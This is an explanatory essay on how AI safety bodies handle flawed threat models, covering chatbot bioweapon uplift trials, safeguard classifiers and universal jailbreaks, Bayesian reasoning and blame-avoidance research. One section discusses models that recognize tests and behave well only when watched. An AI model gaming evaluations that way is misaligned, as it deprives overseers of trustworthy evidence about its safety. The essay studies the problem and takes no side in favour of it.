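# How AI safety institutions might respond when their threat models prove wrong

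## What a threat model is and the ways it can be wrong

AI safety is the work of preventing artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm, whether people misuse it or the systems themselves act in ways their makers did not intend. The worst outcomes that concern the field, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of human control over AI, have not happened, so nobody can estimate them from past cases as an insurer estimates car crashes. People who have to act anyway work from threat models. A threat model is an account of who or what could cause a harm, by what steps, and under what conditions. A shorter gloss appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the policy on catastrophic risk of the company that makes the Claude models: "the specific ways that models might pose threats". (The "models" in that phrase are AI systems. A threat model is a model in the older sense,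 a simplified picture of something.)

A usable threat model has five parts: an actor, a capability that AI gives the actor, a series of steps from intention to damage, the harm at the end, and the safeguards that could stop it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, show how to put numbers on such an account. In its simplest form their calculation is a product:

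expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that every step succeeds × damage per success

Much of the disagreement in this field comes from the third term. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plot has five steps and each succeeds 50 percent of the time. The plot succeeds about 3 percent of the time. An AI system that raises one step to 90 percent raises the total to only about 6 percent, while a system that raises all five to 90 percent raises it to about 59 percent. But if four steps rise to 90 percent and the fifth is at 1 percent, the plot succeeds less than 1 percent of the time. Two experts who agree on nearly everything can therefore reach opposite conclusions because of one step. Murray and colleagues use ranges instead of single numbers because most of the inputs are expert guesses.

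### The novice with a chatbot

One of the most detailed threat models concerns a novice who uses a chatbot to make a biological weapon. Anthropic set out its version in a February 2026 Risk Report.

The actor is an individual or small group with modest resources who wants to commit mass murder. Descriptions of this actor vary. Anthropic's policy gives an undergraduate science degree as a typical background, while *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Testing one of these people does not establish what the other could do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compared the published policies of twelve developers and found that those of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no actor for either weapons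 or cyberattacks.

The capability is expert help on demand. Anthropic has pointed out that the internet is full of contradictory instructions and that a website cannot answer questions when an experiment fails. A good enough AI system could sort through the instructions and troubleshoot the experiment. Anthropic tested part of this by giving people two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25 percent on a grading rubric, while those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63 percent, though every plan contained critical failures.

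A plan is only the start of a biological attack. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, trace the path from gathering information through design, procurement, synthesis, testing and scaling up to release. The crux is tacit knowledge, the bench skill that people usually acquire by practice. If it is scarce and a chatbot cannot supply it, one of the factors multiplied together to estimate the risk stays close to zero. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier. Their evidence includes a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. That case shows that a determined person can manage difficult chemistry, but it is weaker evidence about growing a virus.

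Anthropic gives priority to harm from pathogens that could start a pandemic. It ranks chemical weapons lower, reasoning that an attacker would need many smaller attacks to reach the same scale and that these would offer chances of detection.

The safeguards include classifiers, programs that screen conversations in real time and block dangerous answers. Their design assumes that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which Anthropic calls its core assumption. Anthropic therefore worries most about "universal jailbreaks", tricks that defeat the safeguards for any question in the domain, and pays up to $45,000 to people who report a new one. It concedes that it would have less confidence in its protections if a short exchange were enough. Few threat models identify the assumption most likely to fail this clearly. The safeguards may also not be running, which could make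 the conclusion about risk wrong even if every other part of the account is correct. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had run about 133 million chats with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off, a gap that began in May 2025 and lasted eleven months, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### Who acts on threat models, and what rests on them

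AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind write their threat models into frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on severe risks. These frameworks contain if-then commitments, in which the company promises to apply set safeguards or to stop if a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold. Product launches therefore depend on threat models. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that in August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Overstating a threat loses a developer sales and keeps legitimate biologists from using its best tools, while understating one could lead to deaths.

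Governments have set up institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, to test AI systems and advise ministers. An institute's budget and mandate depend on which dangers are thought to be serious, and so does its hiring, since a virologist cannot easily switch to testing hacking tools. Legislation makes such views even harder to change. When Anthropic proposed legal duties for developers in June 2026, it gave priority to four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development. If one of these risks turned out to be minor, a law modeled on the proposal would still require work on it until legislators amended the law.

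Independent evaluators test models or check developers' reasoning. The nonprofit METR, for example, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of automating research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the argument. Evaluators rely mainly on tests, each built for a particular danger. They also need companies to keep granting them access, and everyone else to trust that they would say so if a company were wrong.

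Advocacy groups campaign for laws and public attention. The Future of Life Institute, for example, organized the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Such groups depend largely on donations, and people who gave money to prevent one catastrophe may not want to fund work on another. Careers are also at stake, both in these groups and in research generally, because someone who has spent a decade on one scenario has a lot to lose if another proves true. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 experts held between March 2023 and February 2024, suggests that the field was divided. Seven accepted to some degree the scenario in which a misaligned AI system takes control, two explicitly rejected it, and some put more weight on instability, inequality or the gradual loss of human influence.

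Forecasters assign dates and probabilities to the events that threat models describe. They range from open platforms such as Metaculus to small teams such as the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. A wrong forecast can damage their reputation for accuracy. It can also misdirect funding at other institutions, which use their dates to decide what to fund first.

### Overstated, understated and misplaced threats

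A threat model can overstate a danger, as may have happened with early chatbots and pandemics. In a classroom exercise at MIT, chatbots took under an hour to name candidate pandemic pathogens and suggest ways of getting them. Controlled studies recounted by Chan and colleagues then found much weaker evidence of danger. OpenAI tested 100 people and found at most a mild, statistically insignificant gain from GPT-4 over the internet alone; the research institute RAND found no significant difference in the viability of attack plans made with and without AI; and a later laboratory trial found no significant gain in the tasks that novices completed. Anyone who read the classroom result as proof that those early chatbots had put a pandemic within a novice's reach was overstating the threat. This conclusion applies only to those systems. In a 2026 study of biosecurity tasks done at a computer, novices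 with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet.

A threat is understated when the danger is larger than claimed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacktivist with stolen access keys and several unconnected criminals who kept up hacking campaigns against many victims at once with Claude's help. Until recently it was reasonable to assume that only states and skilled teams could do this. That assumption set the number of capable actors in the product above too low. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they show that such campaigns occur but are weak evidence of how often.

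A threat model misplaces a threat when the real danger is of a different kind from the one it claims. Anthropic designed the safeguards on its 2025 models mostly to keep novices from recreating known bioweapons, but the five biological cases it made public in September 2026 all involved working scientists. Among them were virologists who reached Claude through a platform built to evade regional blocks and who wanted a grant to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. If the danger lies with trained people inside respectable institutions, safeguards built around novices are aimed at the wrong people. The evidence is too thin to settle whether Anthropic misplaced the threat, because the filters may have turned novices away before they did anything worth reporting, and because Anthropic already had a separate threshold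 for expert teams.

The remedy depends on which error an institution has made. An institution that has overstated a threat needs to relax a safeguard, and one that has understated a threat needs to strengthen a safeguard. If it has misplaced the threat, its total effort may be about right, but it has to move money and people, which is often the hardest of the three remedies to arrange.

### Revision, reframing and how to tell them apart

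An institution revises a threat model when it openly says what was wrong and changes the actions that were based on it. It reframes the model when it keeps the conclusion or the programme but changes the stated reason, scope, date or name without admitting an error. Both produce new wording, so readers cannot tell them apart by the wording alone.

1. Did the institution name the old claim?
2. Did it call that claim wrong?
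3. Did any action change?
4. Would people have accepted the new claim, beforehand, as what the old one meant?

An institution that can answer yes to the first three questions has revised its threat model. The fourth question is for those who deny that there was anything to revise. For example, a campaigner who predicted mass unemployment by a certain year may later say the prediction was about "disruption". Letters to donors and replies to critics from the time will usually show whether anyone, including the campaigner, understood it that way.

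OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, originally tracked persuasion alongside biological and cyber threats. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. It named the old category, but in the sentence announcing the move it listed the new arrangements without judging the old one. The policy did change, since persuasion no longer triggered the framework's thresholds. Few readers of the original framework would have taken "we track this as a severe risk" to mean "our usage rules cover this". The answers are therefore yes, no, yes and no, which makes the change a reframing of scope.

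The decision may also have been sensible, since a policy written for mass-casualty events is poorly suited to propaganda. Reframing is sometimes right. A claim can be true when an institution makes it and become false because the technology or the safeguards changed, in which case admitting error would be inaccurate. Sometimes the original wording was only imprecise. Anthropic (2026) explained a change to one weapons threshold as a way "to better track the threat model of concern", which leaves open whether the old threshold was mistaken or just poorly defined. In biosecurity, an institution may also be unable to publish the details that a full admission would require. Occasionally, the narrower claim is better justified than the broad one was. Anthropic used to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. Its February 2026 report concentrated on chemical and biological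 weapons because knowledge speeds up their development far more, while radiological and nuclear weapons are limited by access to materials.

The four questions measure candour, but they don't show whether the new claim is better than the old one. A distinction that the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos drew in 1970 can help with that. Lakatos observed that scientists seldom abandon a theory when a prediction fails. They keep its core and adjust the secondary assumptions around it, which he thought was often reasonable. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, calculated where to look, and found Neptune in 1846. Lakatos called a change progressive if the amended theory predicts something new and at least some of the new predictions come true. He called a series of changes degenerating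 if it only explains failed predictions after the fact. He imagined an astronomer who never finds the extra planet he proposed. The astronomer first blames a cloud of cosmic dust for hiding the planet, then blames a magnetic field for disturbing the instruments sent to find the cloud.

Anthropic's narrowing does well by this standard because it implies that AI would help a would-be nuclear terrorist much less than a biological one, which trials could check. The case of the novice with a chatbot is still open. A believer can answer the disappointing early studies by saying that the models were too weak. That answer is progressive if it comes with a prediction, for instance that novices using a given generation of models will complete a given laboratory task. It is protective if no result would count against it. Likewise, a sceptic who once held that chatbots add nothing to what is already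 on the internet, and who now holds that gains at a computer do not matter because laboratory work is hard, should be able to name the laboratory result that would change their mind.

Many threat models are too vague to test in this way. Murray and colleagues note that a forecast of "significantly" more damage is much harder to falsify than a forecast of ten times more, which anyone can compare with the next year's losses. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a developer whose framework warned of someone with introductory biology making a weapon scored 0 percent for defining a method of risk modelling. Even precise claims may take years to judge, because Lakatos allowed that a degenerating programme can recover and did not think it irrational to stay with one. He did insist that its defenders publicly record its successes and failures.

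## When evidence counts against a threat model

Evidence counts against a threat model when it is less likely if the model is true than if a rival account is true. People tend to skip this comparison. A year without an AI-assisted attack counts against a threat model only to the extent that an attack was more likely under that model than under its rivals. That difference is small for the rarest and worst harms.

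### What a quiet year is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in the light of evidence, makes the point exact:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if the threat model is true ÷ chance of it if the rival is true)

In a hypothetical threat model, the chance of a serious incident is 30 percent each year, while in a rival model it is 5 percent. Someone who starts out thinking the two are equally likely should lower their belief in the threat model to about 42 percent after one quiet year, which has a 70 percent chance under the threat model and a 95 percent chance under the rival. Five quiet years in a row have a 17 percent chance under the threat model and a 77 percent chance under the rival, which brings belief down to about 18 percent. Even after that large drop, a person who puts 18 percent on a mass-casualty threat still has good reason to pay for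 protection against it. One incident in the sixth year would push belief back up to about 57 percent.

Now suppose that safeguards were in place from the start, and this person believes they cut the threat model's yearly chance from 30 percent to 10 percent. Five quiet years then have a 59 percent chance under the threat model, and the person's belief in it falls only to about 43 percent. Two people can therefore start from the same odds, see the same five years, and finish at 18 and 43 percent because they disagree about the safeguards. They cannot settle that disagreement using the quiet years. Someone who gave even odds that the safeguards worked would finish at about 33 percent on the threat model, and would also think the safeguards are probably working if the threat is real.

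When the predicted disaster is rarer, a few quiet years barely change the probability that the threat model is right. If the chance of disaster is 1 percent a year under the threat model and 0.1 percent under its rival, five years without one lower that probability from 50 percent to about 49 percent. Institutions that worry about such events have to look for evidence in tests, experiments and near misses.

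### Averted, or never there

The safeguards case is an example of the prevention problem, in which a threat that people averted looks like one that never existed. The usual example is the Year 2000 computer problem. Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so software could read 2000 as 1900, and engineers feared failures in banks, hospitals and power grids. By common estimates, companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs. The date passed with only scattered faults, and many people concluded that the fear had been needless. But January would have been calm whether the repairs had worked or there had been little to repair, so people could not tell from the calm which was true.

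The absence of a disaster can't by itself show whether precautions worked or the threat was overstated, but a comparison group can help. Italy, Russia and South Korea started late on Y2K repairs and spent much less than the United States or Britain, yet nothing important collapsed there either. This is good evidence that some of the spending was unnecessary, though it is weaker than it looks because those countries relied less on old custom-built software and suppliers shipped corrected products to customers everywhere. Faults that slipped through also show that the problem was real. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The threat was most likely real but overstated.

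There are few good comparison groups for testing AI threat models. Anthropic's eleven months of contractor chats without bioweapon filters are a weak test, because paid contractors are not the people the filters are meant to stop. Models that anyone can download are more useful, since users can strip out their safeguards. If nobody misuses those models, that is some evidence against the threat itself, though it is weaker evidence about the most capable models, which companies keep on their own servers.

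### Silence read as a warning

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials believed that al-Qaeda had hidden "sleeper cells" in the United States. In 2002 the press reported that as many as 5,000 people in the country had links to the group. The FBI searched hard. In February 2003 its director, Robert Mueller, told the Senate intelligence committee that the greatest threat came from cells the bureau had not yet identified. By early 2005 the FBI had conceded, in an internal report obtained by ABC News, that it had found no true sleeper cells. In February 2005 Mueller told the same committee that he remained very concerned about what the bureau was not seeing.

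By Bayes' rule, a search that finds no hidden cells cannot raise the probability that they exist, because an empty result is at least as likely if there are no cells as if there are some. How far the probability should fall depends on how likely the search was to find a cell if any existed. Starting from 50 percent, an empty result lowers the probability to 17 percent if the search had an 80 percent chance of catching at least one existing cell, but only to 47 percent if it had a 10 percent chance. Someone who still believes in the threat can fairly argue, at most, that the cells are too well hidden for the search to be strong evidence against them.

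One sensible reading of Mueller's position is that the FBI can arrest any cell it knows about, so the remaining worry is the unknown ones, and missing one could cost thousands of lives. That explains why he stayed concerned, but it doesn't explain how years of finding nothing could be a sign of danger, as his testimony suggested.

### The laboratory trial

The AI threat model with the most experimental evidence is the novice with a chatbot, and that evidence has become harder to interpret as models have improved. The quickest experiments are knowledge tests. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model scored 43.8 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work, while virologists working within their own specialties scored 22.1 percent. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI models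 scored about 28 percent on the same test, compared with 5 percent for novices with only the internet.

These tests were more informative when models failed them. A model that cannot answer a virologist's questions is unlikely to guide anyone through virology, so a low score was good evidence of low risk. A high score is much weaker evidence of high risk, because laboratory work involves much that written questions don't cover. Once every leading model passes, the tests no longer show that the risk is low, but they don't prove that it is high. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity" in February 2026 and gave it as one reason for rewriting its safety policy.

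The company also said that it had supported "an extensive wet-lab trial", meaning one done at a laboratory bench. It didn't name the trial, but the description fits one that the nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for that trial, and Anthropic employees helped design and run it. Earlier laboratory studies had been tiny. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two, with eight and ten participants.

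For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups had the internet, and one also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Participants got goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

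Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the cell-growing task alone, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded against 55 percent of the internet group, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance, to 2.62.

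Believers in the threat model had predicted much more than this. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*: 30 forecasters with strong track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median prediction was that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet group would finish. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, with medians of 40 and 30 percent.

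The respondents also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion in damage. After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 left them alone and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. That may look stubborn, but the trial bore on only one part of a long chain. The survey also asked in advance what a different result would mean. If a later trial found that 25 percent of people with AI succeeded and only 5 percent of those without, the median estimate would rise to 0.7 percent. People who say beforehand how far each result would move them are much harder to accuse of explaining a result away. (The second survey also showed respondents one another's forecasts, so the trial was not the only thing that moved them.)

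### Why the result stayed ambiguous

The plainest reason is the trial's low statistical power. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish, but far fewer did, which left little to compare. They calculated that if AI doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would fail to detect it about 64 percent of the time. The result is strong evidence against the large effect that most forecasters expected but weak evidence against a modest one, which could still matter if many people tried.

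The models in the trial were also out of date before the results came out. A researcher at METR (2026) who helped run the trial counted four new frontier models released during it. Participants got GPT-5 partway through and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. Setting up and running the study took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. The results appeared in February 2026, about six months after the last session, whereas a company usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Anthropic said its evidence remained ambiguous mainly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

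Running trials faster will not fix every problem with them. Planned Obsolescence, a blog on AI risk, describes how METR tried to repeat a trial that had found that AI tools slowed programmers down. The tools had since improved so much that participants dropped out or changed what they worked on because they did not want to be assigned to the group without AI. A biology trial that pays novices to attend may avoid this for a while, but finding people who can work without AI will get harder.

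The reason novices failed is disputed, even for the 2025 models. One explanation is that they lacked tacit knowledge, in which case better chatbots will not change much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the transcripts and lab notebooks with colleagues and found another cause, which they report in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* In the DNA assembly task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which made hands-on skill look like the obstacle. But many had asked for a large batch that happened to include the right pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used a combination and method that could have worked, so the success rate among them was 41 percent, about twice the rate that the original count implied.

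Some of the novices failed because the models gave them bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The 41 percent probably would not hold for everyone, since the people who chose correctly may also have been the better experimenters. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Some of the trial's data support them, since more than half of the people without AI grew cells, a task that experts had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. However, about 94 percent of all participants failed to complete the three core tasks, even though somebody else had equipped the laboratory. The forecasters expected only 7 percent of people with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat, which is probably too low if Rodriguez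 and colleagues are right.

No completed repeat appears to have settled the question as of early December 2026. The closest recent study is in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The developer, Reflection, gave novices five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus using either its own model or a competitor's. The study involved no laboratory work, and Reflection says the result is not statistically significant. Reflection's laboratory trials are at an early stage.

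Meanwhile, Anthropic has become less confident in ruling out dangerous capabilities in its models. In June 2026 it judged that its model Mythos 5 fell short of the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In its September report on misuse, the company described its 2025 models as well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but said that for current models "the evidence is no longer certain" (quoted by WDBO, a Florida radio station).

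Real cases can be as hard to interpret as years without incidents. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Anthropic did not accuse the working scientists in that September report of intending harm, but Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, saw state-sponsored biological weapons developers at work. An ordinary virologist and a weapons developer might send very similar requests, so the requests alone do little to show which account is right.

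### Tests that the model recognizes

Threat models about AI systems that act against their makers' wishes have a further problem, because the system being tested may detect the test and adjust its behavior. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that recent models can do this, and that full access to a model's internal parameters and training records does not solve the problem.

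A clean test result is weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model can recognize tests and behave well in them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a dangerous model misbehaves in 60 percent of tests and a safe model never does. If the evaluator starts with a 50 percent probability that the model is dangerous, one clean result lowers it to 29 percent. If the dangerous model recognizes half of the tests and behaves well whenever it does, it misbehaves in only 30 percent of them, and a clean result lowers the probability only to 41 percent. If it recognizes every test, the probability stays at 50 percent, however many times the evaluator repeats the test.

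A model's recognition that it is being tested weakens good results as evidence of safety much more than it weakens bad results as evidence of danger. A model that misbehaves in a test has shown that it can, whether or not it knew it was being watched, although a model that thought the test was a game may have done something it would not do in a real situation.

Evaluators could also repeat the sleeper-cell mistake here. Someone who explains away every clean result by saying the model knew it was a test holds a threat model that no test could count against. That explanation needs its own evidence. Evaluators can measure how often a model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, or compare its behavior on tasks that differ only in how artificial they look. If a model can't tell the difference and still behaves well, people who believe in the danger should become less worried. If evaluators haven't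 checked, they don't know how much a clean result is worth, and they should say so.

This is less of a problem for the biological trials. In those trials, people asked for help with a harmless virus over several weeks, so a model had little reason to suspect that its own intentions were being tested.

### The "crying wolf" charge

Critics of AI safety often say that its advocates have cried wolf. At a New York Times event in December 2024, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo made a broad version of this charge, saying that people had expected everything from trains to electricity to end the world. At the same event, the columnist Kevin Roose described a narrower version, that people were starting to discount the warnings because companies kept releasing AI systems without the world ending.

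The broad version has little historical support. Victorian doctors worried that rail travel could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers had good reason to fear overhead electric wires, which were killing people, but these were fears of local harm. When people feared in 2008 that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and swallow the Earth, physicists could explain why it would not, whereas many AI researchers share the fears about AI. Also, only survivors can look back at a record of extinction warnings, so they will always find that every warning failed. This doesn't apply to smaller catastrophes, which leave witnesses, so a long run of failed warnings about those would count against the people who gave them.

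Defenders reply to the narrower version of the criticism that few predictions have failed because few were definite. The 2023 open letter calling for a pause gave no date for a disaster, and neither did the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk the same year. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast a failure before 2043. Critics often cite GPT-2, which OpenAI held back in 2019 as too dangerous to release in full, but OpenAI's stated worry was misuse such as disinformation, not catastrophe.

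This reply is accurate but only partly reassuring. Someone who never gives a date can't be proved wrong, and "too early" is also the standard excuse of forecasters who were wrong. Some advocates also set their thresholds too low. In 2023 the Future Society, a nonprofit, put models trained with as few as 10²³ computing operations into a class that it said could threaten humanity's existence if seriously misaligned. It proposed that developers withdraw any model in this class that they couldn't show to be trustworthy. Meta had already released a model above that level for anyone to download. A legislator who remembers the proposal has some reason to discount the next threshold, even though the proposal was not a prediction.

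A better defence is that preparing for a disaster with a 10 percent chance of happening is right if the disaster would be bad enough, even though nine times out of ten nothing will happen. One false alarm is therefore weak evidence about whether the warning was reasonable, but a large set of warnings provides much stronger evidence. Someone who gives a 10 percent chance to each of 50 unrelated disasters should expect about five of them to happen, and if the probabilities were right, the chance of seeing none would be about 0.5 percent. Critics and AI safety organizations could both check the organizations' warnings this way, but only those that came with a probability and a date.

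## How fear of blame shapes the response to an error

An organization that checks its old warnings will probably find that some of them were wrong. Its leaders must then decide whether to say so, and their decision depends on both the evidence and how much an admission would hurt them. Political scientists have studied such decisions since the 1980s. Most of this research is about ministers and officials, so its findings are less certain to apply to AI companies and nonprofits, which answer to customers, investors and donors.

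### Why blame outweighs credit

Much of this research builds on *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986), which argues that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. Weaver traced this to voters' "negativity bias", their tendency to react more strongly to losses than to gains. Suppose a policy has a 60 percent chance of helping a group of voters and a 40 percent chance of hurting them by the same amount. The policy helps on average, but if the voters react twice as strongly to a loss as to a gain, the politician who introduces it should expect to lose support (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2).

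Politicians who fear blame keep awkward issues off the agenda, find scapegoats, leave decisions to others or join whichever side is winning. They also give up power that could have earned them credit. For example, a government that ties pensions to inflation gives up the chance to announce a generous increase in order to avoid blame for refusing one.

The same bias may make an overstated AI threat harder for a government institute to correct than an understated one, because the institute fears blame. If it relaxes an unnecessary safeguard, it will get little thanks if nothing happens and a lot of blame if an attack follows. Keeping the safeguard hurts many users, but most of them will never know what they missed. A company that loses sales because of the safeguard has a stronger reason to relax it.

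### Before and after the error

*Blame Avoidance in Comparative Perspective* (Hood, Jennings and Copeland) says that blame arises when people believe that somebody suffered avoidable harm and hold someone responsible for it. An officeholder can try to weaken either belief. *Fighting Fires in Testing Times* (Hood, Jennings and colleagues, 2007) describes three types of strategy for doing so, as classified by the political scientist Christopher Hood. Organizational, or "agency", strategies hand formal responsibility to somebody else. Policy strategies replace judgment with rules or procedures, so that nobody can be accused of choosing badly. Presentational strategies use excuses, justifications and spin to influence what people believe.

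An AI developer could use all three strategies to avoid blame. It could ask an outside evaluator to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, adopt an if-then commitment that leaves its executives no choice, or describe a failed safeguard as a valuable lesson. Doing so doesn't prove a bad motive. An if-then commitment is good for safety because it limits what executives can do under commercial pressure, but it also lets them blame the commitment when a decision turns out badly. Hood argues in *The Blame Game* that some blaming is useful because it helps establish who was responsible.

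Political scientists also distinguish anticipatory blame avoidance, which happens before anything has gone wrong, from reactive blame avoidance, which happens after accusations begin. Anticipatory blame avoidance draws little attention and involves a trade-off, because a minister who delegates a risky decision also gives up the credit if it succeeds. Once accusations begin, the minister has little credit left to protect and will try almost any defence. It is then too late to shift responsibility through delegation or new rules, so the defence depends mostly on how the minister presents what happened.

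A threat model too vague to be proved wrong can work as anticipatory blame avoidance, but it can also be an honest description of what the organization doesn't know. Researchers who study governments also struggle to identify anticipatory blame avoidance, because there is no scandal to study when it succeeds, and an arrangement that deflects blame may exist for some other reason. One way to tell is to compare areas that carry different risks of blame. If an AI organization is precise about most dangers and vague only about those where critics have exposed its mistakes before, blame avoidance becomes a more plausible explanation for the vagueness.

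### Two exam failures

Reactive blame avoidance is easier to observe. Hood and colleagues tested the staged-response hypothesis, which predicts that officeholders under attack will first deny that there is a problem, then admit the problem but deny responsibility when the first denial becomes untenable, and accept responsibility only when the second denial fails too.

The test used two failures in British school-leaving exams. Families cared a great deal about these exams because university places depended on the results. In Scotland in 2000, a new qualification and a new computer system arrived just as two exam boards merged, and 16,748 of about 147,000 candidates had missing or incomplete results. In England in 2002, exam boards faced accusations of moving grade boundaries too far, and regrading eventually raised the overall grades of 1,945 students.

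For each case, the researchers collected stories from six newspapers over about 100 days, 431 in Scotland and 231 in England. They scored the stories on a five-level "blame thermometer". At the lowest level, even the government's usual opponents were quiet. At the highest, its loyalists were turning against it and critics wanted resignations. The researchers measured each day's blame by combining the number of stories with their scores. They then sorted the responses of ministers and exam bodies into nine types.

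| Stage | Types of response |
|---|---|
| Deny the problem | Flat denial; denial that it is serious; denial with an attack on the critics |
| Admit the problem, deny responsibility | Open an inquiry into who is responsible; blame somebody else; accept only minor or technical responsibility |
| Admit both | Explain what went wrong; apologize or take remedial action as an institution; accept personal fault, for instance by resigning |

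They also wanted to know whether a minister's response calmed the press. Press storms fade by themselves, so a minister who happens to apologize as one is fading can look more persuasive than they were. The statistical model allowed for this. In simplified form:

blame tomorrow = usual level + carry-over × (blame today − usual level) + effect of today's response + random variation

The carry-over, the share of a surge above the usual level that would remain the next day without any response, was 0.58 in Scotland and 0.86 in England.

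Ministers in both countries took between two and three weeks to accept full responsibility, and did so only after trying other responses, as the hypothesis predicts. But the earlier responses did not come in the predicted order. Ministers in both countries announced inquiries before they denied anything, and in Scotland they also promised remedies before their first denial. The chief executive of the Scottish exam authority resigned on the third day, while England's exam regulator never accepted responsibility. Even after full admission and the resignation of the English education secretary, Estelle Morris, ministers went back to denying that there had been much of a problem when the number of affected students turned out to be lower than feared.

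Hood and colleagues suggest several reasons for the loose fit. Denial was unrealistic in Scotland, where thousands of students could see that their results were missing. Personality may have mattered, but two cases are too few to tell how much. Ministers could also blame the exam bodies straight away, which let them start in the middle of the sequence. England had delegated more than Scotland, which gave its minister, Morris, more bodies to blame, but she was the one who resigned. *Testing times*, a later journal version of the research, describes the hypothesis as "partially upheld".

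The results on next-day blame are harder to interpret. Seven of the 12 responses tested in England made a detectable difference, but none of the 11 in Scotland did. In England, blame rose after the minister refused an independent inquiry, and rose again the next day when she denied having interfered with the grades. It fell after five other responses, four of which included a remedy or an apology. In three of those four, however, the minister also denied something, so the data can't show that the remedy or apology caused the fall. Morris's resignation, the fullest admission, had no detectable effect on the next day's coverage.

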